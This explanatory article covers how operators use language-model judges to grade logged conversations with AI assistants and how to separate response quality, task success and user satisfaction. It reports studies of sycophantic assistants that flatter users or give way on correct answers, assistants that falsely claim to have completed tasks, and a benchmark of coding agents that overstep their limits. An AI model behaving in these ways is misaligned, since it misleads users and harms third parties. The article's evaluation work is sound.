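# Using language models to evaluate deployed AI assistants' performance and user satisfaction

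## Conversation logs and models used as judges

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer people's requests in conversation. Many assistants also act for their users by looking up orders, changing bookings and moving money. The company or team that runs an assistant, called its operator, stores the conversations in a log. A busy operator collects far more conversations than its staff can read, so it uses a second language model, usually called a judge, to read them. The judge grades each conversation or labels it, noting for example that the customer seemed satisfied, that the assistant left the job unfinished, or that the answer contradicted the returns policy. The operator counts these labels to help decide what to repair and which version of the assistant to keep.

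### What a log holds

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's assistant that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up the order, confirms that the item qualifies and sends a refund request to the payment system. It tells the customer that the refund has been issued and should arrive within five working days. The customer types "ok thanks" and closes the window.

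| Part of the log | Contents in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that ties the entries of this conversation together |
| System instructions | The shop's standing orders to the assistant, including a 30-day refund rule and a duty to confirm eligibility before paying |
| Messages | The complaint, the assistant's reply, the customer's thanks |
| Tool calls | The assistant's requests to other software, with the results: order found, item eligible, refund of $40 accepted |
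| Rating | Empty, because the customer pressed neither thumbs-up nor thumbs-down |
| Later events | Empty, unless the shop links its payment and support records to the log |

Operators can take these fields from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a set of naming conventions from an open-source project for monitoring software. It covers the identifier, the instructions, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls. It also has fields for a judge's score, label and explanation, so operators can store a verdict with the conversation it concerns. A companion page, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, makes the assistant's messages and the system instructions opt-in, so the log lacks the text a judge needs unless the operator turns them on. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a reason to leave them off by default.

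Even a full log omits what happens outside the conversation. If the customer's card has expired and the bank sends the $40 back two days later, the log stays the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, a record of what the assistant wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An assistant can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about files, databases and web pages, and describes newer judges that query these systems before giving a verdict.

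The log also doesn't record the customer's opinion. A customer who writes "Ok thanks" may be relieved, or may have given up and be saying it out of politeness. Whether the customer was satisfied is also a separate question from whether the refund went through. If the customer comes back nine days later to ask where the money is, the log records that complaint under a new identifier, and it looks unrelated until someone matches the two conversations by account. The log may also lack the facts needed to tell whether a reply was right. Luo and Gao (2026), who built language-model judges at Meta, give an example in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* of an assistant that promises delivery to an address in three days. That promise is true for one merchant and false for another, and a judge can't tell which without the merchant's shipping terms.

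### Why operators use judges

Suppose an assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day and each takes three minutes to read. Reading them all would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 400 people reading carefully for six hours each. Two reviewers could read 240, about half of one percent. If a fault spoils one conversation in 500, it affects 100 conversations a day, but the two reviewers will see it only about once every two days, too rarely to tell whether it is a one-off or a pattern. A model used as a judge can read all 50,000, though this requires at least one model call per conversation.

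Luo and Gao reject explicit feedback, the ratings and comments that users give on purpose, as a main source of evidence because most of it comes from a few users. Anthropic adds that it leans towards severe problems and that users seldom explain them. The text of conversations is more promising. Microsoft's *AI Chat Logs Research* argues that chat logs carry richer signals of satisfaction and success than search logs, since people put their reactions into words, and that language models can extract those signals.

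Most operators still use human review. In the practitioner survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used model judges, and 39% used both. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) also describes using both, for five deployed support assistants that handle work ranging from card management to debt. The team tests whether its human raters agree with one another and uses an automatic procedure to tune the model judge's prompt.

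Even before language models, researchers wanted to know how satisfied users were without asking each of them. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a method for spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that gave out train times. A sample of users carries out set tasks and fills in a survey, and a regression then finds the weights that best predict their satisfaction from task success and from measures such as the number of utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. Developers can then use the weights to predict satisfaction from dialogues without collecting more ratings. The paper illustrated this with hypothetical data and warned against applying the weights to other systems. Researchers did apply the method to three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train times; according to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), it could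 predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. By 2021, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, it was used mainly as a baseline for newer techniques. Language models then made it possible to grade a conversation without choosing the measurements beforehand. Several groups tried this, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and its first systematic test. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged which answers were better. With ties excluded, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures made model judges common, but they concern preferences between answers to questions that researchers had written,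 not outcomes such as whether a shop's customer got a refund.

### How a judge is built

Most judges need no training of their own. The operator sends a general-purpose language model a prompt containing the item to be judged and some context. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item, C is the context and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only x and C to go on.

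For the kettle conversation, x is the transcript with its tool calls. C includes the shop's refund policy and a rubric, the written criteria for the grade. Under a workable rubric, the assistant might pass if it confirmed eligibility before paying, refunded the amount the policy allows and promised nothing unsupported by the tool results. The prompt ends with instructions to give a short explanation, then one word that a program can extract and count. The conversation rightly passes under this rubric, although the customer with the expired card never received the $40.

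*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies with such systems, includes a judge prompt for an assistant at the company Honeycomb that turned plain-English requests into database queries. The prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines for evaluating queries and three worked examples, each with a critique in the style of the company's own expert and a verdict of "good" or "bad". The model had to write a critique of each new query before giving a verdict. After three rounds of revision, the judge's verdicts matched the expert's more than 90% of the time on a set of queries in which about half were failures. The guide recommends writing critiques in enough detail for a new employee to understand them.

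Zheng and colleagues also had the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The explanation helps a reviewer find the passage at issue, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, cautions that the stated reasoning may differ from the actual process.

The information an operator gives the judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk and produced 400 runs, 100 of them correct and 300 with a single planted fault. Some faults, such as paying out without the eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A mid-sized open model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs from which the faulty ones were made just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it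 to check each one, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarm on the 100 correct runs. But a judge tends to find what its instructions direct it to look for, and this one then neglected the reply. Mohammadi had also planted four invented promises in replies, and the step-checking judge flagged one of them every time and the other three only once in 42 cases.

Reference material helps in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had first worked out independently. For a model judging customer support conversations, the equivalent reference material is the policy text and the order record.

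Luo and Gao split the work among many small judges. Each judge answers one yes/no question about the whole conversation and explains its reasoning, and all of them use the same versioned store of business facts. Fixed rules then combine the answers into a result. The judges see whole conversations because some of the worst faults don't show in any single turn, such as when an assistant asks again for an order number that the customer has already given. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, with a prompt that allows the answer "Unknown" so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to make something up.

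### Single grades, comparisons and scales

The judge for the kettle conversation grades one item on its own, which Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading. They contrast it with pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparison can reveal small differences that separate grades miss, and its results change less when the operator changes the judge model. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 190 for twenty. The order of the answers also matters. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. They then ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if it held both times.

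Logs are also hard to use for comparisons because they hold only one answer to each request. To compare two versions of the assistant on the kettle complaint, the shop would have to run the complaint through the other version. The comparison becomes less reliable after the first reply, because the customer's next message responded to the original assistant and may make no sense after a different answer. For routine work on logs, teams therefore rely mostly on single grades, and they use comparisons when choosing between versions.

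A grade can be a pass or fail, or a number on a scale, such as the 1 to 10 rating that Zheng and colleagues asked for. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* argues firmly against scales, because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4 or what a team should do about either. A pass/fail verdict forces the person who writes the rubric to decide what counts. The objection to pass/fail is that it loses information. Anthropic advises giving partial credit, because a support assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done meaningfully better than one that fails at once. Luo and Gao's design partly addresses both concerns. Its judges answer only yes or no, but rules combine their answers to sort conversations into seven end states, including full resolution, partial resolution and failure because the merchant never supplied the necessary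 information.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

An operator tests a judge by having people grade some of the same conversations and using their grades, called human labels, as the reference. Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 conversations, and each calls 90 of them good.

| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
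| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The person found ten bad conversations and the judge flagged two of them, so its sensitivity is 20%. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that the judge passes. It passed 82 of 90, so its specificity is 91%.

The two raters agree on 84 conversations out of 100, which looks respectable. But two raters who each handed out "good" at random to 90% of conversations would agree nearly as often. Both would say "good" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "bad" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% by chance alone. Kappa, or Cohen's kappa, is the agreement left after subtracting chance, as a share of the most that could be left:

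κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. A judge that labeled every conversation good would agree with the person 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the table, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero.

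One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.75 against the human labels if half of all conversations are bad, but only 0.36 if 2% are bad. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding assistants that overstep their limits, one judge's kappa was 0.85 on improper file reading and −0.01 on tampering with system settings. Tampering was so rare that a few disagreements caused the low score despite high raw agreement.

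For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by sensitivity and specificity, which don't change just because failures become rarer. Luo and Gao use the sum of the two minus one, which is 0 for an uninformative judge and 1 for a perfect one. In the table it is 0.11, the same as kappa, because the person and the judge called the same number of conversations bad. All of these figures require enough failures to be reliable. The table has ten, so changing the judge's verdict on one of them moves sensitivity by ten percentage points. If 2% of conversations fail, people have to label about 5,000 random conversations to find 100 failures.

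## Response quality, task success and user satisfaction

An operator has to decide which of three main things its judge should measure. Response quality is how good an answer is by a stated standard, whatever the user thought of it. Task success is whether what the user wanted done was done. User satisfaction is the user's own assessment of how well the assistant met their needs. Researchers don't always distinguish between the last two. In *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) cite a definition of satisfaction as the fulfilment of a user's desire or goal, which taken literally is task success. They also call satisfaction subjective, but task success can be a matter of fact, such as whether $40 has reached a customer's account.

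Small changes to the kettle case can change each measure without affecting the other two. With the expired card, only task success changes, because the assistant gives the same reply and the customer leaves just as satisfied. If the assistant issues the refund without checking eligibility and the order happens to qualify, only response quality falls, because the customer still gets the $40 and is pleased. If a customer who expected an apology gets the same reply and refund, only satisfaction changes.

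### Cases where the measures disagree

| Case | Response quality | Task success | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether a herbal remedy cures migraine, and the assistant wrongly agrees that it does | Low | No: the user wanted to know and now believes something false | High, perhaps for good |
| A customer asks for a refund on day 45, and the assistant declines under the 30-day rule | High | No refund | Low |
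| A user who wants to restart a phone asks how to "reset" it and gets accurate instructions for erasing it | High for the question as worded, low for the likely need | No | Low |
| A student asks for the answer to an equation and gets a lesson in solving it | High by a teacher's standard | No by the student's request, perhaps yes by the school's aim | Low |
| A user claims a tax deduction on the assistant's wrong advice and hears from the tax office a month later | Low | No | High, then low |

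An assistant can respond correctly and still fail the customer's task, as when it follows a shop's policy and refuses a refund. If the shop counts this conversation as the same kind of failure as a payment system crash, its success rate will go up whenever the assistant breaks the policy and grants a refund. The shop needs a separate label for requests that the assistant correctly declined.

In the phone example, the quality rating depends on how the rubric treats a badly worded question. A judge that compares the answer with the wording will pass it, but one that considers what the person probably wanted will fail it, because the assistant should have asked before explaining how to erase everything on the phone. In the student example, a school may have installed the assistant to teach, while the student wanted to finish the homework.

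In the tax case, the answer was wrong and the task had failed from the start. The log stayed the same all month, and the user's satisfaction changed only because their knowledge did.

### The argument for measuring satisfaction

There is a good case for setting the other two measures aside and simply asking users. It has four premises:

1. Users know their own needs.
2. They can tell whether the assistant met those needs.
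3. What they report is what they think.
4. Nobody else's interest counts.

If all four conditions hold, an operator that wants to know how well its assistant serves users should measure what those users report. The conditions hold well enough for much everyday use, such as rewording an email. Problems arise when users want advice, ask about unfamiliar facts or describe disputes with other people.

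### Users know their own needs

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model judges predict users' satisfaction. It used 6,474 assistant replies from conversations in which 90 people planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study, and rated the replies from 1 to 5. Scores from judges with general instructions correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.36 for a judge that also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings and requirements. A short recommendation can satisfy one user and disappoint another who wanted detailed steps, and a judge can't distinguish between them without their history.

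But people may want something other than what they need. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave objective advice. Yet in a separate study by the same group, people with a personal problem cared much less about emotional support when they imagined taking the problem to an AI system than when they imagined taking it to someone close, so people's expectations of what they will want from an assistant poorly predict what they choose after trying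 one.

A defender of the premise can answer that feeling understood is a need like any other, and that an operator who overrules the user's choice is imposing its own values. I think this answers an outsider's disapproval, but not the objection of a user who later disagrees with their own choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found users who had sent messages drafted by Claude to romantic partners or relatives, then came back regretting it. "It wasn't me" was a typical complaint. These users judged the exchange bad by their own standards, and a rating given when the draft arrived would have missed that.

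### They can tell whether those needs were met

People often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge whether its response is correct. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, makes this problem worse. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a plain one with no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the plain version 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with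 one of the versions. They were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, which averaged 3.76 out of 5, than with the plain one, which averaged 4.41. Satisfaction with the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from satisfaction with the plain version, even though the most sycophantic one had nearly always given way in the first test.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and the accuracy-first version's tone may have put people off. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and another model rated the final emails about equally good whichever version people had used.

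One solution is to ask people later, once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with people who used an assistant while deciding whether to buy something. They rated their satisfaction right after the decision and again after learning its consequences. For a model trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction dropped significantly between the two ratings. An operator would also catch the tax error by asking for a second rating, provided they can still reach the user.

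It would not catch the herbal remedy if the user never learns the truth, and the study of Claude conversations suggests that this happens. Sharma and colleagues had a language model label conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant leads someone to a false belief, makes their moral judgements for them, or takes over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

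The researchers measured user approval of such conversations in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations labelled as moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had happened, approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had handed over a moral judgement or an action. Part of that drop follows from the method, because the labelling model counted regret as one sign of harm. The result for false beliefs is harder to attribute to the method, and in most of those cases the users kept the false belief.

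The ratings are limited evidence because people who rate are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The labels are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's label, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates mild cases, which the analysis left out, from moderate ones, which it counted. Even so, approval was higher, when it should have been lower if users noticed these risks and disliked them.

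Users cannot notice some effects of an assistant, even in hindsight. In the largest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people were assigned to an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, those with the agreeable one found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social contacts (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. No participant could have reported this small difference, because it appears only when the groups are compared. In a British trial with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice, without an improvement in well-being (Luettgau,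 Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

### What they report is what they think

A rating can misrepresent a user's opinion, even though users have little reason to lie on a feedback form. Some people rate generously out of politeness, and others press thumbs-down because they dislike a returns policy that the assistant explained correctly. People also use scales differently, so a 4 from a generous rater may mean no more than a 3 from a strict one. Wang and colleagues found that their judge agreed better with users when they adjusted its scores to each person's usual range.

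These problems are reasons to treat ratings with care, but weaker reasons to replace them with a third party's reading of the user's mood, which is usually further from the truth. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that disappointed them. The task was to detect which user messages came right after such a reply, as 17.8% did. On a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% from the user's message alone, and the best method tested reached about 33%. When GPT-5.1 also saw the assistant's reply, its score fell to 19.9%, and in one example it seems to have mistaken an ordinary change of subject for displeasure.

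One reason for the gap is that users don't type much of what they feel. A user who was unhappy with a draft Instagram profile replied only "SHORTER", which looks like routine editing. Another reason is that a user's mood may not be about the assistant. A customer can be furious about a cracked kettle but quite satisfied with how the assistant dealt with it, and a judge that looks for angry words will wrongly rate that customer as dissatisfied. Outside readers also fill in what users leave unsaid with their own expectations of a good answer.

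Siro and colleagues predicted satisfaction with whole conversations at a correlation of about 0.80, far above the 0.36 that Wang and colleagues reached for single replies. But Siro and colleagues' ratings came from crowd workers who read 200 conversations between other people, and the model made its predictions from the workers' own scores for qualities such as relevance and task completion. The correlation therefore reflects how consistently readers judge a conversation, and the people who had asked for recommendations might have disagreed with all of those readers.

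### Nobody else's interest counts

This premise is the easiest to refute, since many conversations concern someone who isn't there. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They then tested the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 people.

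In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and where the forum had decided that the poster was. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or faulted them. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the supportive replies were GPT-4o's actual replies, and the critical ones were versions rewritten to follow the forum's reasoning. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own to a model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

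| Supportive compared with critical replies | First imagined-dispute study | Second imagined-dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Across the three experiments, participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first study and the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to use the same source again after a supportive reply. Making the tone warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change how they judged the dispute, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply. They called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those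 who had read support.

An operator that measured only satisfaction would have picked the supportive model every time, and the people on the other side of the quarrels would have received fewer apologies. The harm is clearer in the imagined disputes, where there was an independent verdict that an apology was due. The live chat had no such verdict, and the critical model faulted everyone, including people who may have behaved well and had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being criticised. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant, and people still found the agreeable one more helpful.

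User satisfaction is not a sufficient measure even if, as its defenders can argue, an assistant works for its user and rules can protect everybody else. Somebody still has to check that the assistant followed the rules, and that check measures response quality. In the shop example, the shop sets its 30-day limit, and the assistant should please the customer as much as it can within that limit. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it is roughly how businesses treat their human staff.

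### What to specify before measuring

An operator has to choose whose standard applies before anyone writes a judge prompt. A customer may want a refund on day 45 that the shop's policy doesn't allow, and a student and a school can also want different things. The operator can report both standards as separate figures, but if it blends them into one score, nobody will know whether a drop means unhappier customers or a stricter policy. The choice also determines who can supply the human labels, because a returns specialist can judge whether a refusal followed the policy, but only the customer can say whether they were satisfied.

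The operator also needs to decide when to survey customers. When a conversation ends, the customer can say whether the assistant was clear and courteous, but it is too early to know whether a promised refund arrived, and it may take months to learn whether tax advice was right. Fewer people will respond to a later survey, and the operator may have replaced the assistant by then. A practical compromise is to survey everyone at the end of the conversation, follow up with a sample later, and report the two results separately.

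An evaluation also has to specify which part of the conversation its verdict covers. A customer may get a refund but fail to change a delivery address, and a single label for the whole conversation will be wrong about one of these tasks. People value different things in a single reply than in a whole conversation. In the study by Siro and colleagues, crowd workers' satisfaction with a reply was most closely related to its relevance, while their satisfaction with the whole conversation depended more on whether it had aroused interest in a new film and completed the task.

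For the kettle shop, a usable specification would evaluate each refund request separately, even when a conversation contains other business. It would count a request as successful if payment records show that the money reached the customer and had not bounced back after ten working days. Requests that the policy excludes would go in a separate column, where a judge checks whether the assistant was right to decline. At the end of the conversation, the shop would ask the customer how well the assistant had handled the refund.

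## Estimating satisfaction from ratings, behaviour and text

If the shop asks the kettle customer how well the assistant handled the refund, it will probably get no answer. Most operators have ratings from only a small minority of users. To estimate how satisfied the rest were, they use implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as thanking, rephrasing or leaving, or they have a language model read what users typed. Ratings still matter, because they are usually the only record of users' own opinions that operators can check these estimates against.

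### Who gives ratings

*From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) describes a chatbot at Amazon that answers questions from a collection of source articles. Users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer. In February, users asked 1,413 questions and rated 58 of the answers, or 4%. In March, they asked 6,616 and rated 212, or 3%. In both months, more than four in five ratings were negative.

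By contrast, ratings of OpenHands, an open-source assistant that writes and repairs software, are mostly positive. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, analysed more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 users. Whenever the assistant finished a piece of work, a request for a rating from one to five stars appeared in the chat window. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, giving an average of 4.07 stars. OpenHands may be the better product, but a request that appears just as the work ends may also draw ratings from satisfied users who would never look for a thumbs-up button. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

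Chen and colleagues compared rated with unrated sessions on 15 features, including the user's tone and the assistant's mistakes. Users who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages, while the other differences were small. The researchers infer that silent users run into much the same problems. This inference is reasonable for the features they measured, but they could not compare the two groups' satisfaction.

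Strength of feeling probably also affects who leaves a rating. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's collection of case summaries, OpenAI gets most of its ratings from people whose experience was extremely good or extremely bad. A customer who gets a refund after explaining the problem twice is unlikely to leave a rating, so minor faults like this rarely show up in ratings.

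### What a small response rate can establish

Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant, 2% of them rate it and 80% of those approve. The operator knows that 1,600 people were satisfied and 400 were not. It knows nothing about the other 98,000. If all of them were dissatisfied, true satisfaction is 1.6%, and if all of them were satisfied, it is 99.6%. In general,

true satisfaction = r × p + (1 − r) × q

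where r is the share of users who rate, p is the share of raters who approve, and q is the unknown share of non-raters who were satisfied. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always 1 − r wide, here 98 percentage points. A bigger user base doesn't narrow it. With 100 million users, two million ratings would fix p almost exactly and leave q as unknown as before. For the answers that Amazon's chatbot gave in March, the same calculation gives a range from 0.5% to 97.3%.

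The extremes are implausible, and an operator can narrow the range by assuming something about who rates. An operator who reports 80% satisfaction is assuming that q equals p, meaning that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. A weaker assumption is that neither group is more than three times as likely to rate as the other. Since the ratings contain four approvals for every disapproval, the true odds of satisfaction are then between 4 to 3 (about 57%), if satisfied users are three times as likely to rate, and 12 to 1 (about 92%), if dissatisfied users are.

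| Assumption about who rates | Satisfied users overall |
|---|---|
| No non-rater was satisfied | 1.6% |
| Satisfied users rate three times as readily | 57% |
| Raters resemble everyone else | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users rate three times as readily | 92% |
| Every non-rater was satisfied | 99.6% |

Some operators disregard the level of the approval rate and track only its changes, assuming that a constant bias cancels out when they compare one month with the next. This works only while the same kinds of people keep rating. A redesigned rating button or an influx of new users can change the approval rate even when nobody's satisfaction has changed.

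The Amazon team had this problem when it updated its chatbot between February and March, while the number of questions more than quadrupled. Zhao and colleagues estimated the update's effect in two ways. In the direct method, they compared ratings before and after the update, adjusting for user characteristics, and found an improvement of 0.164. In the other, they had a language model score the answers on six qualities, such as whether the sources supported them. They then fitted a model that predicted ratings from these scores, applied it to 3,302 questions, most of them unrated, and found a decline of 0.059. Both results were statistically significant.

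The researchers trust the second estimate more because it includes users who gave no rating. But they fitted the model to rated answers, so it corrects the bias only if users who don't rate respond to the same qualities in the same way as those who do. The direct estimate is also uncertain, since it rests on 134 ratings and the share of thumbs-up across all the ratings fell from 17% to 15%. Both methods showed a decline on the questions that the update was meant to improve, but the decline was 0.362 by one method and 0.029 by the other.

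Raising the response rate helps more than using a more sophisticated model. If the operator picks 1,000 users at random, asks them one short question, sends reminders and gets 600 answers with 80% approval, satisfaction among the 1,000 is between 48% and 88%, whatever the other 400 think. That range is still wide, but the 600 answers are better evidence of user satisfaction than two million volunteered ratings.

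### Why each implicit signal is ambiguous

Microsoft credits clicks on results pages with driving the improvement of search engines since the early 2000s. Most conversations with an assistant produce no such clicks, so operators look at what users do next.

*Rephrasing.* People often repeat a request because the first answer failed. In the conversations studied by Saito and colleagues, a Polish speaker asked ChatGPT to work out how many seats three parties had won. ChatGPT explained the method, and the user, who marked that reply as disappointing, sent the request again almost word for word. A Japanese speaker also restated which television broadcast they meant after ChatGPT misunderstood, but did not mark the reply as disappointing. People also rephrase because their first question was careless, or because an answer has shown them what they should have asked.

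*Correcting the assistant.* ZenML reports that OpenAI infers negative feedback when a user tells ChatGPT that it is wrong and explains why. But corrections can also accompany approval. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to identify which behaviour accompanied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A polite, cooperative correction counted towards satisfaction, while pointing out an error that the assistant then failed to acknowledge counted towards dissatisfaction.

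The kettle customer's "ok thanks" may be relief or habit. Positive reactions also depend on what people ask for. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users may be thanking the assistant for answering requests that its operator would have wanted it to refuse.

On Bing Copilot, follow-up questions and long, varied conversations were associated with thumbs-up ratings, but in OpenHands a long exchange was often a bad sign. Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated OpenHands sessions and found users sending message after message because tests kept failing or software was missing. Short sessions can also be a bad sign. Users sent 32% fewer messages when OpenHands ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and they also rated it lower. The researchers take this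 to mean that people gave up sooner.

The relationship between a conversation's length and the user's satisfaction depends on the request, and an operator can measure how much. Ay, Freddi and colleagues (2025), in *Conversation logs as a source of insight*, predicted satisfaction scores for a customer-service chatbot. General features of the log, such as the number of user messages, explained 10% of the variation in scores between customers. Adding the type of request raised this to 27%. The accuracy of the predictions varied considerably between areas of support.

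*Leaving or changing the subject.* Customers may close the window or move on to another question either because they got what they came for or because they gave up. Lin and colleagues include a "Sudden End" in their list of signs of dissatisfaction for Bing Copilot, but they define it as an ending that leaves the user's request unfulfilled. To apply that definition, the judge must first decide whether the assistant completed the task, so the estimate of satisfaction depends on an estimate of task success.

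Regular use shows that an assistant is better than the alternatives for the people who keep using it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that daily messages per active user rose over time among people who had joined in the same quarter. They attribute the rise to better models and to users gradually discovering new uses. However, the figure leaves out anyone who was inactive in the week being measured, including people who had quit in annoyance. Customers of the kettle shop may also return to its assistant because their refund never came, or because the shop has no telephone number.

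An action that commits the user to the assistant's answer should be better evidence of satisfaction than a polite phrase. In OpenHands, ratings were higher when the session included a "push", which sends code to a shared repository, but the correlation was only 0.12. Some developers presumably push a flawed draft because they plan to fix it themselves.

### SPUR

A program that counts thanks or repeated questions can't tell these cases apart, but a language model can read them in context. It still needs to know which signs matter for the assistant in question. Lin and colleagues, who worked mainly at Microsoft, designed a method called Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), which derives the signs from rated conversations in three steps:

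1. **Extract reasons.** GPT-4 reads a conversation that ended in a thumbs-up and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. The prompt tells it to rely only on the text and to answer "NONE" if it finds nothing. A matching prompt asks for signs of dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs-down.
2. **Condense them into a rubric.** Thousands of reasons wouldn't fit in one prompt, so GPT-4 takes them in batches of 100. It summarises the first batch as a rubric of up to ten items, then reads that rubric together with the next batch and writes a new one, until no reasons remain. The result is one rubric for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction.
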